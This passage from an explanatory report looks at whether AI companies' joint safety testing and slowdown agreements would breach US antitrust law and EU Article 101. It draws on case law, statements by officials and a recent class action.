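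Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explain, courts condemn some agreements outright, including those between competitors simply to limit output. They judge most others under the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harms. An agreement on a common test method would probably fall under this rule. An agreement among rivals not to release a model before day 30 is riskier, because it restricts when they can compete.

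An agreement made for safety reasons can still violate antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was unreasonable.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected to Amodei's request within days. He said that, in his personal opinion, companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers to protect them from challengers, which he called "moat-digging", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made much the same complaint.

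Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since an expensive test can keep small rivals out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. His suspicion applies more to that request than to a narrow waiver for discussing dangers. It also doesn't show that safety rules are unnecessary, since a legislature could protect small developers by applying the tests only to the most capable models and paying for part of the work.

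Others reply that the companies need no exemption. OpenAI's Lehane saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern and alluded to a 2014 policy statement that told companies they could generally share technical information about cyber threats. The statement is a useful model for sharing news of a dangerous fault, but it doesn't cover agreements on release dates.

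The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standards organisation could work within existing law, while another warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

American companies currently have little official guidance on cooperating with competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, notes that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines without replacing them. The agencies are now consulting on new ones. New guidance would help, but it wouldn't bind courts or stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company of agreeing to slow AI development, according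 to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. It allows an exception if the benefits are large enough, consumers share them, the restrictions are necessary and real competition remains. The European Commission's guidelines treat standards fairly leniently if anyone affected can help set them, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. Huijts thinks AI companies could discuss common safety standards under Article 101 if they don't make it harder for other companies to enter the market or grow.

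European officials have given the companies mixed signals about an AI slowdown. Von der Leyen backed the call for a slowdown and promised to invite the leading laboratories to discuss it, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said a deal to slow down was unrealistic because somebody would always want to speed up. She preferred an international agreement on safety rules.

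A compulsory minimum would avoid much of the competition problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a promise to its rivals. A private agreement not to exceed a standard would be much harder to defend. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. AI companies that agreed never to test for longer than the 30 days a standard required would be taking a similar risk.
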